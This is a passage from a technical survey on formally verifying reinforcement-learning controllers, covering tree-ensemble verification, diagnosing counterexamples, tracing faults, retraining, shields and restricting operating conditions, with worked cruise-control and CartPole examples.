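König and colleagues accept that some of their counterexamples could be artifacts of loose bounds. They argue that this effect is either absent or too small to harm the training, because training on the counterexamples clearly helped. In their heading, they make the stronger claim that the counterexamples "represent concrete failures".

The improvement doesn't support that conclusion. A false alarm usually occurs close to a real limit, for example when the pole tilts almost far enough to count as a failure. Practice in such states can improve a controller even if it would never have failed there. A mixture of real and false counterexamples could also improve it.

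The comparison loop doesn't settle the question on CartPole because it differs in two ways, with episodes that start neither from counterexamples nor from mid-run states. A fairer test would add a third loop that starts from ordinary mid-run states. If that loop did as well as the one that starts from counterexamples, the benefit would come from more varied starting points.

For CartPole, more direct evidence in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite. König and colleagues took the part of the start set that led to the first reported violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the violation was reported. Those 16 violations were therefore false alarms, although the trees may still fail at a later step.

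Each step typically made a box at most 0.02% wider than it should have been in any dimension. But as in the three-leaf example, a box that barely crosses a threshold produces a new piece with a different action, and the errors accumulate.

The claim is much better supported for MountainCar, where simulation found a real failure in 98.6% of the unproven start regions. This evidence is convincing because it comes from running the controller, and it doesn't depend on whether the training succeeded.

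### Controllers made of many trees

In a *tree ensemble*, each of several trees gives every action a score, and the controller takes the action with the highest total score. The action is now constant only within a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with 256 leaves each have up to 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, such combinations, although most contain no states.

Jain and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by grouping states according to which conditions they satisfy, such as whether a variable exceeds some value. A solver then checks, for each pair of groups, whether the controller can move the system from a state in one group to a state in the other. If no chain of such moves leads from a start state to an unsafe state, the controller is safe for an unlimited number of steps. If a chain exists but no real run follows it, the method adds conditions that split the groups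 more finely.

Veritas, a solver specialized for tree ensembles, was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles were also usually much faster to verify than the networks they imitated. In several cases, a proof for the trees took seconds, while the attempt to verify the network ran out of time after 12 hours.

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) tested a different approach on 30 of these ensembles. They represent a set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no questions about a state's bits. The diagram stores repeated parts only once. Their most successful version computes the controller's choices only for the states reached at the current step.

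This version solved 27 of the 30 problems, compared with 26 for Jain and colleagues' method. The main gain was speed on some of the harder problems, with one taking 12 seconds instead of 2,118 and another 2 seconds instead of 1,075. Slower versions solved two more, which left one ensemble of 20 trees undecided. For that ensemble, the search showed only that no path of up to 28 steps leads to an unsafe state.

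The 30 problems involve tasks such as stacking blocks and storing aircraft parts, where every variable is a whole number within fixed limits. The diagrams can represent such states exactly. CartPole has continuous variables and nonlinear motion, so these results don't mean that it is close to being solved.

### What a tree gives up

On simple tasks, a tree can often replace a network without losing performance. VIPER's trees matched their networks on Pong, toy Pong and CartPole, and a tree with only three nodes achieved a perfect score on CartPole. Most of Jain and colleagues' ensembles also performed about as well as the networks they imitated, though not always on the logistics task with aircraft parts.

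Trees get larger when a task needs finely graded actions. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues did not report verifying it. A tree this large loses much of its advantage, because people can't easily read it and a set of states may cross many of its thresholds.

Sadraddini and colleagues found a clearer example with a pendulum next to a springy wall. Their trees could apply only a few fixed levels of torque. They worked very well near the wall, where a constant torque is enough, but failed from many states in which the pendulum leaned away from the wall and moved slowly. A linear formula at each leaf would allow finer control and keep the regions as boxes, but it would make the calculation at each step harder.

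Decision trees speed up verification most when checking single decisions. For the Pong tree, measuring how far the inputs could change before the action changed took under 2.9 seconds per state. The network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller today.

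Over many steps, ease of verification depends more on whether the actions are fixed or vary smoothly than on whether the controller is a tree or a network. CORA's 500-decision proof for a CartPole network covered far more steps than VESPA's proofs, but it used a much smaller start set and a network that could vary the strength of each push. A network limited to full pushes left or right would switch as abruptly as a tree, and it would be harder to split the states exactly along its boundaries. For tasks with a few fixed actions, a small tree is therefore the better choice if it performs well enough. If the controller can vary its force smoothly, a network may be easier to verify over many steps.

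## Deciding whether a reported failure is real and what caused it

Most of the first CartPole violations that VESPA reported were false alarms. Other reports describe a real mistake in a state that the system never enters, or a crash that no controller could have prevented. Before changing a controller, a developer should therefore answer five questions:

1. Does the failure recur when the exact controller runs with the exact dynamics?
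2. Can the system enter the reported state from a permitted start?
3. Could other actions have avoided the failure?
4. How likely is the failure in use, and how severe?
5. Does the cause lie in the controller, its inputs, or the rule and model behind the check?

The cruise controller from earlier sections brakes fully at gaps of 50 meters or less and otherwise holds its speed. Suppose it now decides only once a second. The car starts 50 to 100 meters behind the front car with a closing speed of 20 m/s, so full braking needs 40 meters. A verifier that checks single decisions reports that the controller holds its speed at a gap of 55 meters, although one second later the gap will be too short for braking.

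### Replaying the failure

A replay starts from the reported state and uses the deployed controller's weights, number format, timing and disturbances. Here the gap shrinks from 55 to 35 meters in the first second. The controller then brakes, but the car hits the one in front 2.6 seconds later at a relative speed of about 7 m/s, which confirms that the failure is real.

If the replay passes, the developer can compare it with the reported run step by step to find the first difference. A range that slowly widens around the replayed run suggests over-approximation, while a sudden difference suggests that the model doesn't match the simulator. If the report covers a whole region, the developer should replay runs from several starting points in it, or split the region and verify the parts again.

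Replays also show how often a bad decision leads to an accident. Corsi and colleagues started robot-navigation controllers near inputs for which a verifier had found unsafe decisions. The robots collided in 17% to 23% of these runs, compared with 1% to 2% of ordinary runs.

### Checking that the state can occur

A search that runs forward from permitted starting states shows how the system reaches the failure. A single-decision verifier doesn't show this path, because it considers all inputs in the admissible set, whether or not the system can reach them. In the example, a car that starts at 95 meters passes through 75 and then 55, so the reported state can occur.

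A reported failure at a gap of 55 meters and a closing speed of 30 m/s cannot be real, because the system never reaches that state. Every run starts at 20 m/s, the front car keeps a steady speed and the controller never accelerates, so it is an invariant that the closing speed never exceeds 20 m/s.

If no simple invariant shows that the failure state is unreachable, the developer can compute an over-approximation of the reachable set. Any state outside this set is unreachable. For a state inside it, the developer still has to search for a run that leads there. Recording an unreachable failure is safer than deleting it, because a retrained controller might reach that state.

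Cameras add another difficulty, since most arrays of pixels are not images a camera would record. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) avoids such inputs by searching over vehicle positions and rendering the camera's view from each one.

### Separating avoidable failures from lost states

If the car started only 30 meters behind the front car, no controller could prevent the crash. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) therefore call a state a *bug* only if some other controller could do better from it.

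One study tested neural-network policies on planning tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, using random actions to generate many of the test states. In six domains where every action can be undone, all the failures were avoidable. In three domains with dead ends, the goal was still reachable from only 0%, 1.1% and 4.6% of the states where the policy failed, so almost none of those failures were the policy's fault.

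To prove that a failure was avoidable, it is enough to find one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from the same state. Steinmetz and colleagues' simplest test tries different actions for up to two steps and then returns control to the policy. If the policy then reaches the goal, the original state is a bug. This test confirmed 98% of the avoidable failures in the package-delivery domain but only 20% in another, so an unsuccessful test is weak evidence that a failure was unavoidable.

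Another shortcut is to compare how the policy does from two states, one easier than the other. If it does worse from the easier state, that state is a bug. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) automates this comparison for planning tasks. *Gimitest* (2026) applies the idea to CartPole by taking starting states that the controller handles and reducing the pole's angle to make them easier, and it reports more than 100 bugs.

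I suspect some of these reported failures are not bugs, because a smaller angle does not always make the task easier. A pole that leans left while rotating right is already on its way back up, and if it leaned less, it would swing further past upright. Comparing angles is more convincing when the pole starts at rest.

Another way to show that a failure was avoidable is to find a second controller that survives from the same state. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) builds tests on comparisons between policies.

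### Finding the decision to blame

A bug state can come before the mistake that causes the failure. If a car turns a corner and much later accelerates into a wall, every state since the corner is a bug, even though the turn was fine. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, look for the *fault*, the decision that takes the system from a safe state to a lost one. A state is safe if some controller could still guarantee avoiding failure, and lost if none could.

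For the cruise controller, the run from 95 meters looks like this:

| Time | Gap | Smallest gap if the car braked now | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 95 m | 55 m | hold speed |
| 1 s | 75 m | 35 m | hold speed |
| 2 s | 55 m | 15 m | hold speed |
| 3 s | 35 m | crash | brake |

The last safe state is at 2 seconds, and the fault is the decision to hold speed then. Earlier decisions had left enough room to brake, and no later decision could have prevented the crash.

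In a system without randomness, a lost state leads only to other lost states. If the start is safe, a developer can therefore find the fault by binary search, testing the middle state of the run and then continuing in the half where the state changes from safe to lost. A 500-step CartPole run needs about nine tests. VESPA always goes back ten actions, which may be too few or more than necessary.

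When outcomes are random, a run can enter a lost state, return to a safe one by luck and leave it again, so it may contain several faults. Jain and colleagues work backward through the whole run and reuse earlier results. On 13 domains, including CartPole, their most effective method found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that a failing run can also contain no fault, if it is already lost at the start.

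The hard part is proving that a state is lost, because this means ruling out every alternative. For the car, a formula is enough. For a system with a few continuous variables, the Hamilton–Jacobi method gives an approximate answer if it assumes the best possible action at every step. For a finite set of states, Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, describe a procedure that works backward from the failures:

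1. Mark every failed state as lost.
2. Mark an action as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if all of its actions are unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The unmarked states are safe.

This takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there are too many lost states to go through. TarjanSafe, a forward search introduced by Jain and colleagues, is usually much faster because it only has to find one safe way to continue. In the worst case, however, it follows every path separately, and Schmalz and Jain construct a task in which more than a billion paths connect 62 states. Their algorithm, iPI, starts with one policy and changes it only where it leads to a lost state. It is about as fast as TarjanSafe on ordinary problems and avoids the exponential worst case.

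Jain and colleagues also measure how many decisions would have to change to avoid a failure. For the car, changing one decision is enough. If it brakes when the gap is 55 meters, the gap is 37.5 meters at the next decision, and the controller then keeps braking without further changes.

Decisions after the fault can still affect the damage. If the controller had also held its speed at 35 meters, the car would have crashed at about 16 m/s instead of 7.

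Tracing a failure to a single bad decision works only for rules about what must never happen. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example that amounts to two connected rooms, each with an exit, and a controller that always walks to the other room. The controller never gets out, but no single move is at fault, because each leads to a room with an exit and so could be part of a successful route.

### Estimating likelihood and severity

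The developer needs the whole failure region, not just the failure from 95 meters, to know how common such failures are. The gap shrinks by 20 meters between decisions, so braking begins at a gap between 30 and 50 meters, and the car crashes if that gap is below 40.

| Starting gap | Gap when braking begins | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 60 m | 30 to 40 m | crash |
| 60 to 70 m | 40 to 50 m | safe |
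| 70 to 80 m | 30 to 40 m | crash |
| 80 to 90 m | 40 to 50 m | safe |
| 90 to 100 m | 30 to 40 m | crash |

If all starting gaps are equally likely, 60% of runs end in a crash. That rate falls to 0% if the car's sensor always detects the front car at 80 to 90 meters, and rises to 100% if the sensor always detects it at 90 to 100 meters.

Speed at impact is a natural measure of severity. If braking begins at a gap of g meters, the car hits the one in front at √(400 − 10g) m/s, which is never more than 10 m/s here. Steinmetz and colleagues measure a bug's severity as the difference between the controller's result and the best possible one. For the run from 95 meters, that difference is about 7 m/s, because braking in time would have avoided the impact.

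Ordinary tests can badly underestimate how likely a failure is. Corsi and colleagues tested 25 controllers on a grid game for 500 episodes each (about 120,000 actions) and saw no collisions. Their verifier still found failing inputs for every controller, and runs that started near these inputs ended in collisions 1% to 2% of the time.

### Testing a suspected cause

To test a suspected cause, the developer changes one thing and replays the failure:

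| Change | Likely cause if the failure disappears |
| --- | --- |
| Use a network trained from other random initial weights | This particular network |
| Give the controller the true state instead of an estimate | Perception |
| Hide one feature of the input | That feature |
| Let the controller decide more often | Timing |
| Use smaller time steps in the simulator | The model |
| Remove unrealistic disturbances | The property |

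If the cruise controller decides twice a second, the gap shrinks by only 10 meters between decisions. Braking then always begins above 40 meters, and the crashes disappear. They also disappear if the controller still decides once a second but brakes at gaps of up to 60 meters. The braking threshold and the decision interval therefore cause the crashes together. Similarly, in Toy Pong, either changing the tree or lengthening the paddle stopped the oscillating paddle from missing the ball.

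Corsi and colleagues tried the change in the first row of the table. They started four navigation controllers near inputs that had made a fifth one fail. The four collided in 1% to 3% of these runs, about as often as usual, but in 17% to 21% of runs started near their own failing inputs. All five controllers had learned the same task with the same algorithm, so the failures came from the individual networks and not from especially difficult places in the task.

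Larger networks also failed on more inputs. On the navigation task, the average share of failing inputs rose from 1.7% for networks with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% for those with six layers of 256. These averages cover only four controllers per size, and the results for the smaller networks varied widely.

### Grouping failures

Grouping failures makes a long list easier to diagnose. *Learning from the Test* (2026) groups them by location. It divides the range of each start variable into equal intervals, usually five, and counts the grid cells that contain at least one failure, regardless of how many each contains.

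This does not count the causes of failure, though. The cruise controller's starting gaps would fall into five cells, three of which contain failures. Those failures all have the same cause, which the developer can see by grouping the runs by the gap at which braking begins.

The example also shows why a failure region is more useful than a single failure. A developer who knew only about the crash from 95 meters might suspect that the controller handles distant cars badly. A safe run from 85 meters and a crash from 75 would add to the confusion. In the full map, the failures repeat every 20 meters, exactly how far the gap shrinks between decisions, which points to timing as the cause.

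### Failures that begin with an image

Chakraborty and Bansal used maps in this way to diagnose a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. The controller fails if the aircraft moves 10 meters or more from the centerline.

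Researchers placed about a million states on a grid, rendered the camera image for each one in a flight simulator and recorded the controller's steering command. They then used a Hamilton–Jacobi computation to find the starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, while they estimated that simulating a run from every state would take 67.5 days.

They also repeated the computation with perfect position estimates. If a start fails only with the network's estimates, errors in those estimates caused the failure. If it fails in both cases, recovery from that start may be impossible, or the steering formula may be too weak. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two causes because it uses the same formula both times.

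The failures that perception caused fell into several groups:

- Near the edge of the runway and facing outward, the camera saw little of the runway, and the network's estimates were poor.
- The failure region was larger on the right of the centerline than on the left. With perfect estimates it was symmetric. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees less of the runway when the aircraft is on the right. No single failing run would have revealed this.
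- From some starts, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered toward it.

Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to find one failure of the last kind. To test whether the marking was the cause, Chakraborty and Bansal covered it with a patch in the color of the runway, and the aircraft then stayed on the runway from the same start. The aircraft also stayed on the runway at night, when the marking was hard to see. When they pasted brighter versions of the marking into the night image, the error in the estimated position grew. Together, these results are strong evidence that the marking caused the failure.

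Chakraborty and Bansal's second study, of an indoor robot, has weaker evidence for some of its explanations. The robot drove into one wall as if it were open floor. When the wall had a different color, the network chose a better route, so the color was at least part of the cause. The robot also drove into a glass door, supposedly because the floor was visible through the glass. That explanation is plausible, but they report no similar test of it. They also did most of the sorting by hand.

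In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal extended the runway analysis to different times of day and cloud conditions. They trained a network to approximate the value function, which took about 15 hours, compared with 19 using a grid. Neither method proves anything about the images between the sampled states, so a developer should still replay the failures that either one reports. Lin and colleagues later obtained a guarantee by assuming limits on the estimation error.

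Clouds made little difference, because the controller blurs the image before using it. Darkness helped from some starting positions and caused failures from others where the centerline was hard to see. The size of the network's estimation error did not reliably predict failure, because the aircraft recovered from some large errors and some small ones eventually took it off the runway. Sorting images by estimation error would therefore have put many of them in the wrong group.

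Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a detector on the failing images. The aircraft slows down slightly whenever the detector recognizes a dangerous image. This reduced the share of failing states from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the failures may only have been delayed, because the aircraft would take 20 seconds to stop at the reported 25 images per second, and the analysis covered only ten seconds.

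Retraining the original network on failing images shrank the failure region by 20%. But on a different runway, the retrained controller failed from some starting states that the original had handled safely.

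## Using failures to choose, retrain, guard or restrict a controller

A developer who has confirmed a failure can pick a different controller, retrain the current one, add a guard that overrides its unsafe actions, or keep the controller out of the conditions in which it fails. Retraining can remove some failures and create others, as it did with the runway controller.

### Choosing among trained controllers

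Training starts from random weights, so repeating it produces controllers with similar scores but different failures. A developer can train many of them, discard those that perform badly, verify the rest against the same rules and keep any that pass.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) did this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot has seven distance sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart, and can move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. They trained networks with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

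The verifier checked six rules. Three forbid driving into a nearby obstacle when the robot has room to turn. The other three forbid turning on the spot forever, either by alternating left and right or by turning in full circles. A full circle takes 12 decisions, and relating the sensor readings from one decision to the next would normally require a map of the surroundings. A map is unnecessary here because each turn equals the angle between neighboring sensors, so a turn shifts the readings by one place and adds one new reading.

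| Training algorithm | Networks | Passed all three collision rules | Passed all six rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDQN | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 4 | 0 |
| PPO | 260 | 24 | 2 |

A developer could hardly have used success rates to find the two networks that passed verification. Ordinary testing is also less reliable with a large pool, because some of the 780 networks would pass a random test by luck. A sound proof rules out such lucky passes regardless of the number of candidates.

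Gradient attacks found 1,421 violations of the collision rules, while the verifier found 2,126. A developer who relied on the attacks would have thought some networks were safer than they were.

A controller that satisfies the rules may still perform its task poorly. One of the two remaining networks moves forward only if an obstacle is at least twice as far away as the other network requires, so it may take long detours or fail to reach a target near a wall. The collision rules also cover only one step and one nearby obstacle, so a network that satisfies them could still collide in other situations.

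Sometimes no candidate controller passes verification. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks and found none that was safe for every input. The five best networks on one task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found failing inputs for all five.

### Retraining on counterexamples

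If every candidate fails, the developer can use the failures as training material:

1. Verify the controller, and stop if the proof succeeds.
2. Otherwise, collect counterexamples.
3. Find a better action for each one, or set a penalty for the bad action.
4. Retrain the controller and return to step 1.

*Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) used an early version of this loop for simulated cars and quadrotors that had to follow a fixed path. A conventional controller that plans several steps ahead supplied the better actions. It was too slow to be practical for steering the vehicles, but it could be used to train a small network. The loop succeeded in 44 of 50 cases, but it used a falsifier instead of a verifier, so success means only that the falsifier found no more failures within its time limit.

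#### Why the loop may never end

With a complete verifier, the repair loop ends only when the controller is safe, but it may never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) give a simple example in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A model outputs θ − x, and the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The repair may change only θ and should keep it as close to zero as possible, so the correct answer is θ = 1.

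Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1/6. The smallest repair is θ = 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, and each repair sets θ to the new counterexample. The counterexamples are all genuine, but they approach 1/2 without reaching it, so θ never gets near 1.

A verifier that always returns the worst violation would have returned x = 1 first, and one repair would have been enough. Boetius and colleagues proved that, with such a verifier, the loop always ends for linear models if the input set is bounded with flat sides, because the worst violation then lies at one of the set's finitely many corners. They proved a similar result for single ReLU units.

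In a larger network, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the input set and can move after each repair. Boetius and colleagues found examples with unbounded inputs in which the repair loop never ends. They left open whether it always ends for networks with bounded inputs, which include most controllers.

Searching for the worst violation often takes more time than it saves. On ACAS Xu networks, the repair loop usually needed fewer rounds when it used the worst violations but finished sooner when it used the first counterexample the verifier found. Fast attacks also sped up the repair of an image classifier, and the verifier took over once the attacks found no more counterexamples.

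#### Why old failures return

Boetius and colleagues treat every past counterexample as a constraint on the next repair, so the repaired network cannot fail on the same input again. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee this, because it only adds examples or penalties, and each change to the weights affects the network's output for many inputs.

Further training can make a network break a rule it previously obeyed. Amir and colleagues saved five versions of each robot-navigation network at different stages of training and checked whether each version could turn in circles forever. They found cases in which one version could not but a later version could: 21 with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the network. These networks were trained without counterexamples, but a repair that uses the same algorithms carries the same risk.

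A developer should therefore keep all earlier counterexamples as tests and verify every rule again after each round, including those the previous version passed.

### Training on points or on regions

A repair based on a single counterexample can leave other failures in place. The one-unit controller from earlier sections, f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9), fails when its output exceeds 0.05, so it fails for every x above 0.95. Suppose the verifier reports x = 0.96, where the output is 0.06. Changing 0.9 to 0.91 fixes that input, but every x above 0.96 still fails. A developer who knows the whole failure region can train on its largest input, x = 1. Changing 0.9 to 0.95 fixes that input and all the others.

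*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to full networks. The method computes the exact failure regions and trains the network on their corners. The network is linear within each region, so the output furthest from safety always occurs at a corner. The method pairs each corner with the safe output nearest to the network's unsafe one and adds the pair to the training data. In reinforcement learning, it starts new episodes from the corners and penalizes unsafe actions.

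Yang and colleagues tested the method on HCAS networks with 300 units and on a controller that lands a simulated rocket. They report that it repaired every unsafe network with negligible loss of performance. Retraining changes the linear pieces, so the region between the old corners may still be unsafe even if the outputs at those corners are safe. The method therefore recalculates the failure regions after each round, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

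In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a controller to stay safe over many steps. They divide the start states into cells and use α,β-CROWN to bound where each cell can lead after one step. If a bound overlaps the unsafe states, the size of the overlap becomes a training penalty, which pushes the whole bound toward safety. Training then extends to two steps, three steps and so on. The method also stores cells that came close to failing at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that training for step 50 doesn't undo safety at step 10.

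If some cells remain unproven, the method groups them by the kind of violation and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. The start state determines which copy takes control. Lane following needed one controller, and the two-dimensional quadrotor needed four to get past fixed obstacles.

The table compares the results with the best figure from five other methods, which encourage safety in training but don't train on a verifier's bounds.

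| Task | State variables | Steps proved, best other method | Steps proved, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
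| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

The proofs cover 15 to 80 steps of 500-step episodes. The evidence for the remaining steps is simulation from 10 million sampled starts, none of which led to a failure. The proofs apply to neural-network models that only approximate the vehicles' original equations of motion.

In lane following, the reward fell by 44%, possibly because the penalty applies to the verifier's bounds, which can overlap the unsafe states even when the car would be safe. The controller then learns to avoid false alarms as well as real failures, which can make it too cautious. VESPA's retraining on unproven regions also lowered the average score on CartPole, but not on MountainCar.

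Training on regions is better suited to a controller that must pass a proof. Single counterexamples take less computation to find, and the developer can replay them to check that they are real failures, so they make sense for the early rounds, when failures are easy to find. Adding harder situations to training without a verifier is less reliable, as Prebet and colleagues' second highway network showed.

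### Guarding the controller

A shield checks the controller's action before the machine carries it out and substitutes another if the action is unsafe. This protects the system without changing the network, but the check takes time at every step.

On Particle World, a simple navigation task, Corsi and colleagues found that a full shield eliminated collisions, which occurred at rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without it. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but each episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute. Most of that time went into checking actions that were already safe.

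Their solution is to run the shield only where the controller might fail:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not.
2. A complete verifier checks every box labeled safe and relabels any box that contains a failure.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. Particle World had about 60,000, and checking whether the current input lies in any of them would itself be slow.
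4. At run time, the shield switches on only when the input lies in one of the merged boxes.

Merging can add safe inputs to the map but never removes unsafe ones, so at worst the shield runs more often than necessary. The verifier ran once per network, before deployment, and took about two hours on a computing cluster.

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing time with a full shield, relative to none | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
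| Computing time with the map | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

Even with the map, the slowdown on Particle World is large. Its absolute size depends on the shield, which had to check 1,000 logical formulas here, so a simpler shield would run faster.

#### If the map misses a region

Unlike a full shield, one that relies on the map stays off in any failure region the map misses, so the controller's unsafe actions go ahead. Step 2 of the procedure rules this out by proving that every unmapped input is safe. Corsi and colleagues skipped that step for robot navigation to save time, so the larger savings in the right-hand column come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

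Even a small region missing from the failure map can matter a great deal. Alarm controller B from an earlier section soon reaches the 2% of inputs on which it fails, and stays there. If the map missed that 2%, the shield would be off for almost every decision that needed it.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, describe a guard that depends less on its map. They record the states that lead to collisions in training and use ε-ProVe to map the unsafe regions around them. A barrier function then keeps the robot away from those regions and from any obstacle that its sensors detect. At each step, the guard finds the smallest change to the robot's speed and turning rate that satisfies

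rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0,

where h is positive at a safe distance and zero at the limit, and α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with h. The robot may approach an obstacle, but more and more slowly, and it may not cross the limit. If the map misses a region, the limit around detected obstacles still applies.

In simulation, the guard eliminated collisions for a wheeled robot and a boat, and both reached their targets more often. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100% and the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero. Success improved partly because the guard got the robot moving again when its controller had left it stuck. The guard adds no navigation skill, so it can't help a controller that hasn't learned to reach the target.

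The real-robot figures are averages from ten runs. A robot that collides in 24.9% of its runs would have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The published formula for the safe distance requires more clearance as the robot moves away from a mapped unsafe region, which is probably a misprint. Anyone who builds this guard should derive the safe distance again and check that the barrier condition still holds.

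#### Acting early enough

A guard can also fail if it checks only one step ahead. A shield that blocks only actions causing a collision within the next second would let the cruise controller hold its speed at a gap of 55 meters, even though doing so made its crash unavoidable.

The shield has to check whether full braking will still be enough at the next decision, as Teuber and colleagues' monitor does. It then brakes at 55 meters and prevents the crash. The map must likewise mark the states in which the controller makes the decision that causes the crash, not only the states just before impact.

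The shield therefore needs its own proof. Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that barrier functions and other certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A shield can still be worthwhile, because a simple rule such as "brake if you must" is easier to verify than a network. But if the shield often overrides the controller, the simple rule determines much of the system's behavior, and the system may perform its task poorly.

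### Restricting the operating conditions

The last response leaves the controller unchanged and limits where it may operate. Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu proof, for example, holds only when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. A developer can derive such a limit from a failure map as follows:

1. Start with the conditions that the verifier proved safe, not with everything outside the known failures.
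2. Choose a simple set inside them that the operator can measure and enforce, such as a speed range.
3. Leave a margin for measurement errors.
4. Verify the closed loop again for exactly this set.
5. Decide what happens outside it, such as refusing to start or switching to a backup controller.

The fourth step is necessary because a map of single decisions doesn't show where the controller will take the system next. For example, starting alarm controller B only at temperatures below its failure region doesn't prevent failures, because the controller soon moves the temperature into that region.

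The same kind of limit works for controller A, which fails above 0.95. Controller A always moves the temperature halfway toward 0.5, so a temperature that starts at or below 0.95 stays within that limit. This is the proof required for the reduced set, and controller B has no equivalent.

Even a restriction based on a map of start states can fail when a variable that the map held fixed changes. The cruise controller's map fixed the closing speed at 20 m/s, and at that speed the car never crashes from starting gaps of 80 to 90 meters. Restricting the controller to these gaps would not make it safe at 21 m/s, where full braking needs 44.1 meters and the car crashes from every starting gap between 80 and 86 meters.

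Limiting the speed works better because it addresses the cause. If the closing speed is w, the car loses at most w meters between decisions, so braking begins at a gap of more than 50 − w. Full braking needs w²/10 meters. Every starting gap of 50 meters or more is therefore safe if

w²/10 ≤ 50 − w,

which holds for closing speeds up to about 17.9 m/s. The proof still assumes that the front car keeps a steady speed and that the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

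A restriction is useful only if someone can enforce it. For example, a pilot can limit the speed of their own aircraft but not the intruder's. In the CartPole competition benchmark, the proof covers 2.6% of the original volume of starting states, so the operator would have to position the cart and pole much more precisely before every run to stay within it.

Wu and colleagues' method can recover some of the excluded conditions. It pairs start regions with controllers proven safe there, then retrains for the remaining regions. If the developer stops early, the regions proved so far form the permitted set, and later rounds can add to it. The permission lasts only for the number of steps the proof covers.

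### Which response to use

The responses work best in combination, and the developer can decide in this order:

1. **No controller could have avoided the failure.** Restrict the conditions or change the machine, for example by fitting stronger brakes. Another network, more training or a shield won't help.
2. **The failure was avoidable, but the sensors or the timing caused it.** Fix that cause first. A shield that relies on the same faulty position estimate may make the same mistake as the controller.
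3. **The failure belongs to one network.** Look for another network that passes the same rules, since this is usually cheaper than repair if the candidates already exist.
4. **The failures cover many inputs or recur across networks.** Retrain on the failure regions, and compare the task score before and after.
5. **Small failure regions remain.** Add a shield if it can find a safe action in time, and run it everywhere the controller lacks a proof.
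6. **No such shield is available.** Restrict the controller to conditions with a proof. If nobody can enforce them, don't deploy it.

For the cruise controller, the unavoidable crash from 30 meters falls under the first rule. The crash from 95 meters falls under the second, because changing the timing prevents it without retraining.

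## What a passed verification guarantees

Restricting a controller to the conditions covered by a proof only helps if the proof applies to the machine in use. A passed verification supports the claim that the controller will not violate the specified property within the time horizon, if the machine behaves as modeled and begins in one of the specified start states. A proof about a single decision covers a set of inputs instead of start states, and its horizon is that one decision.

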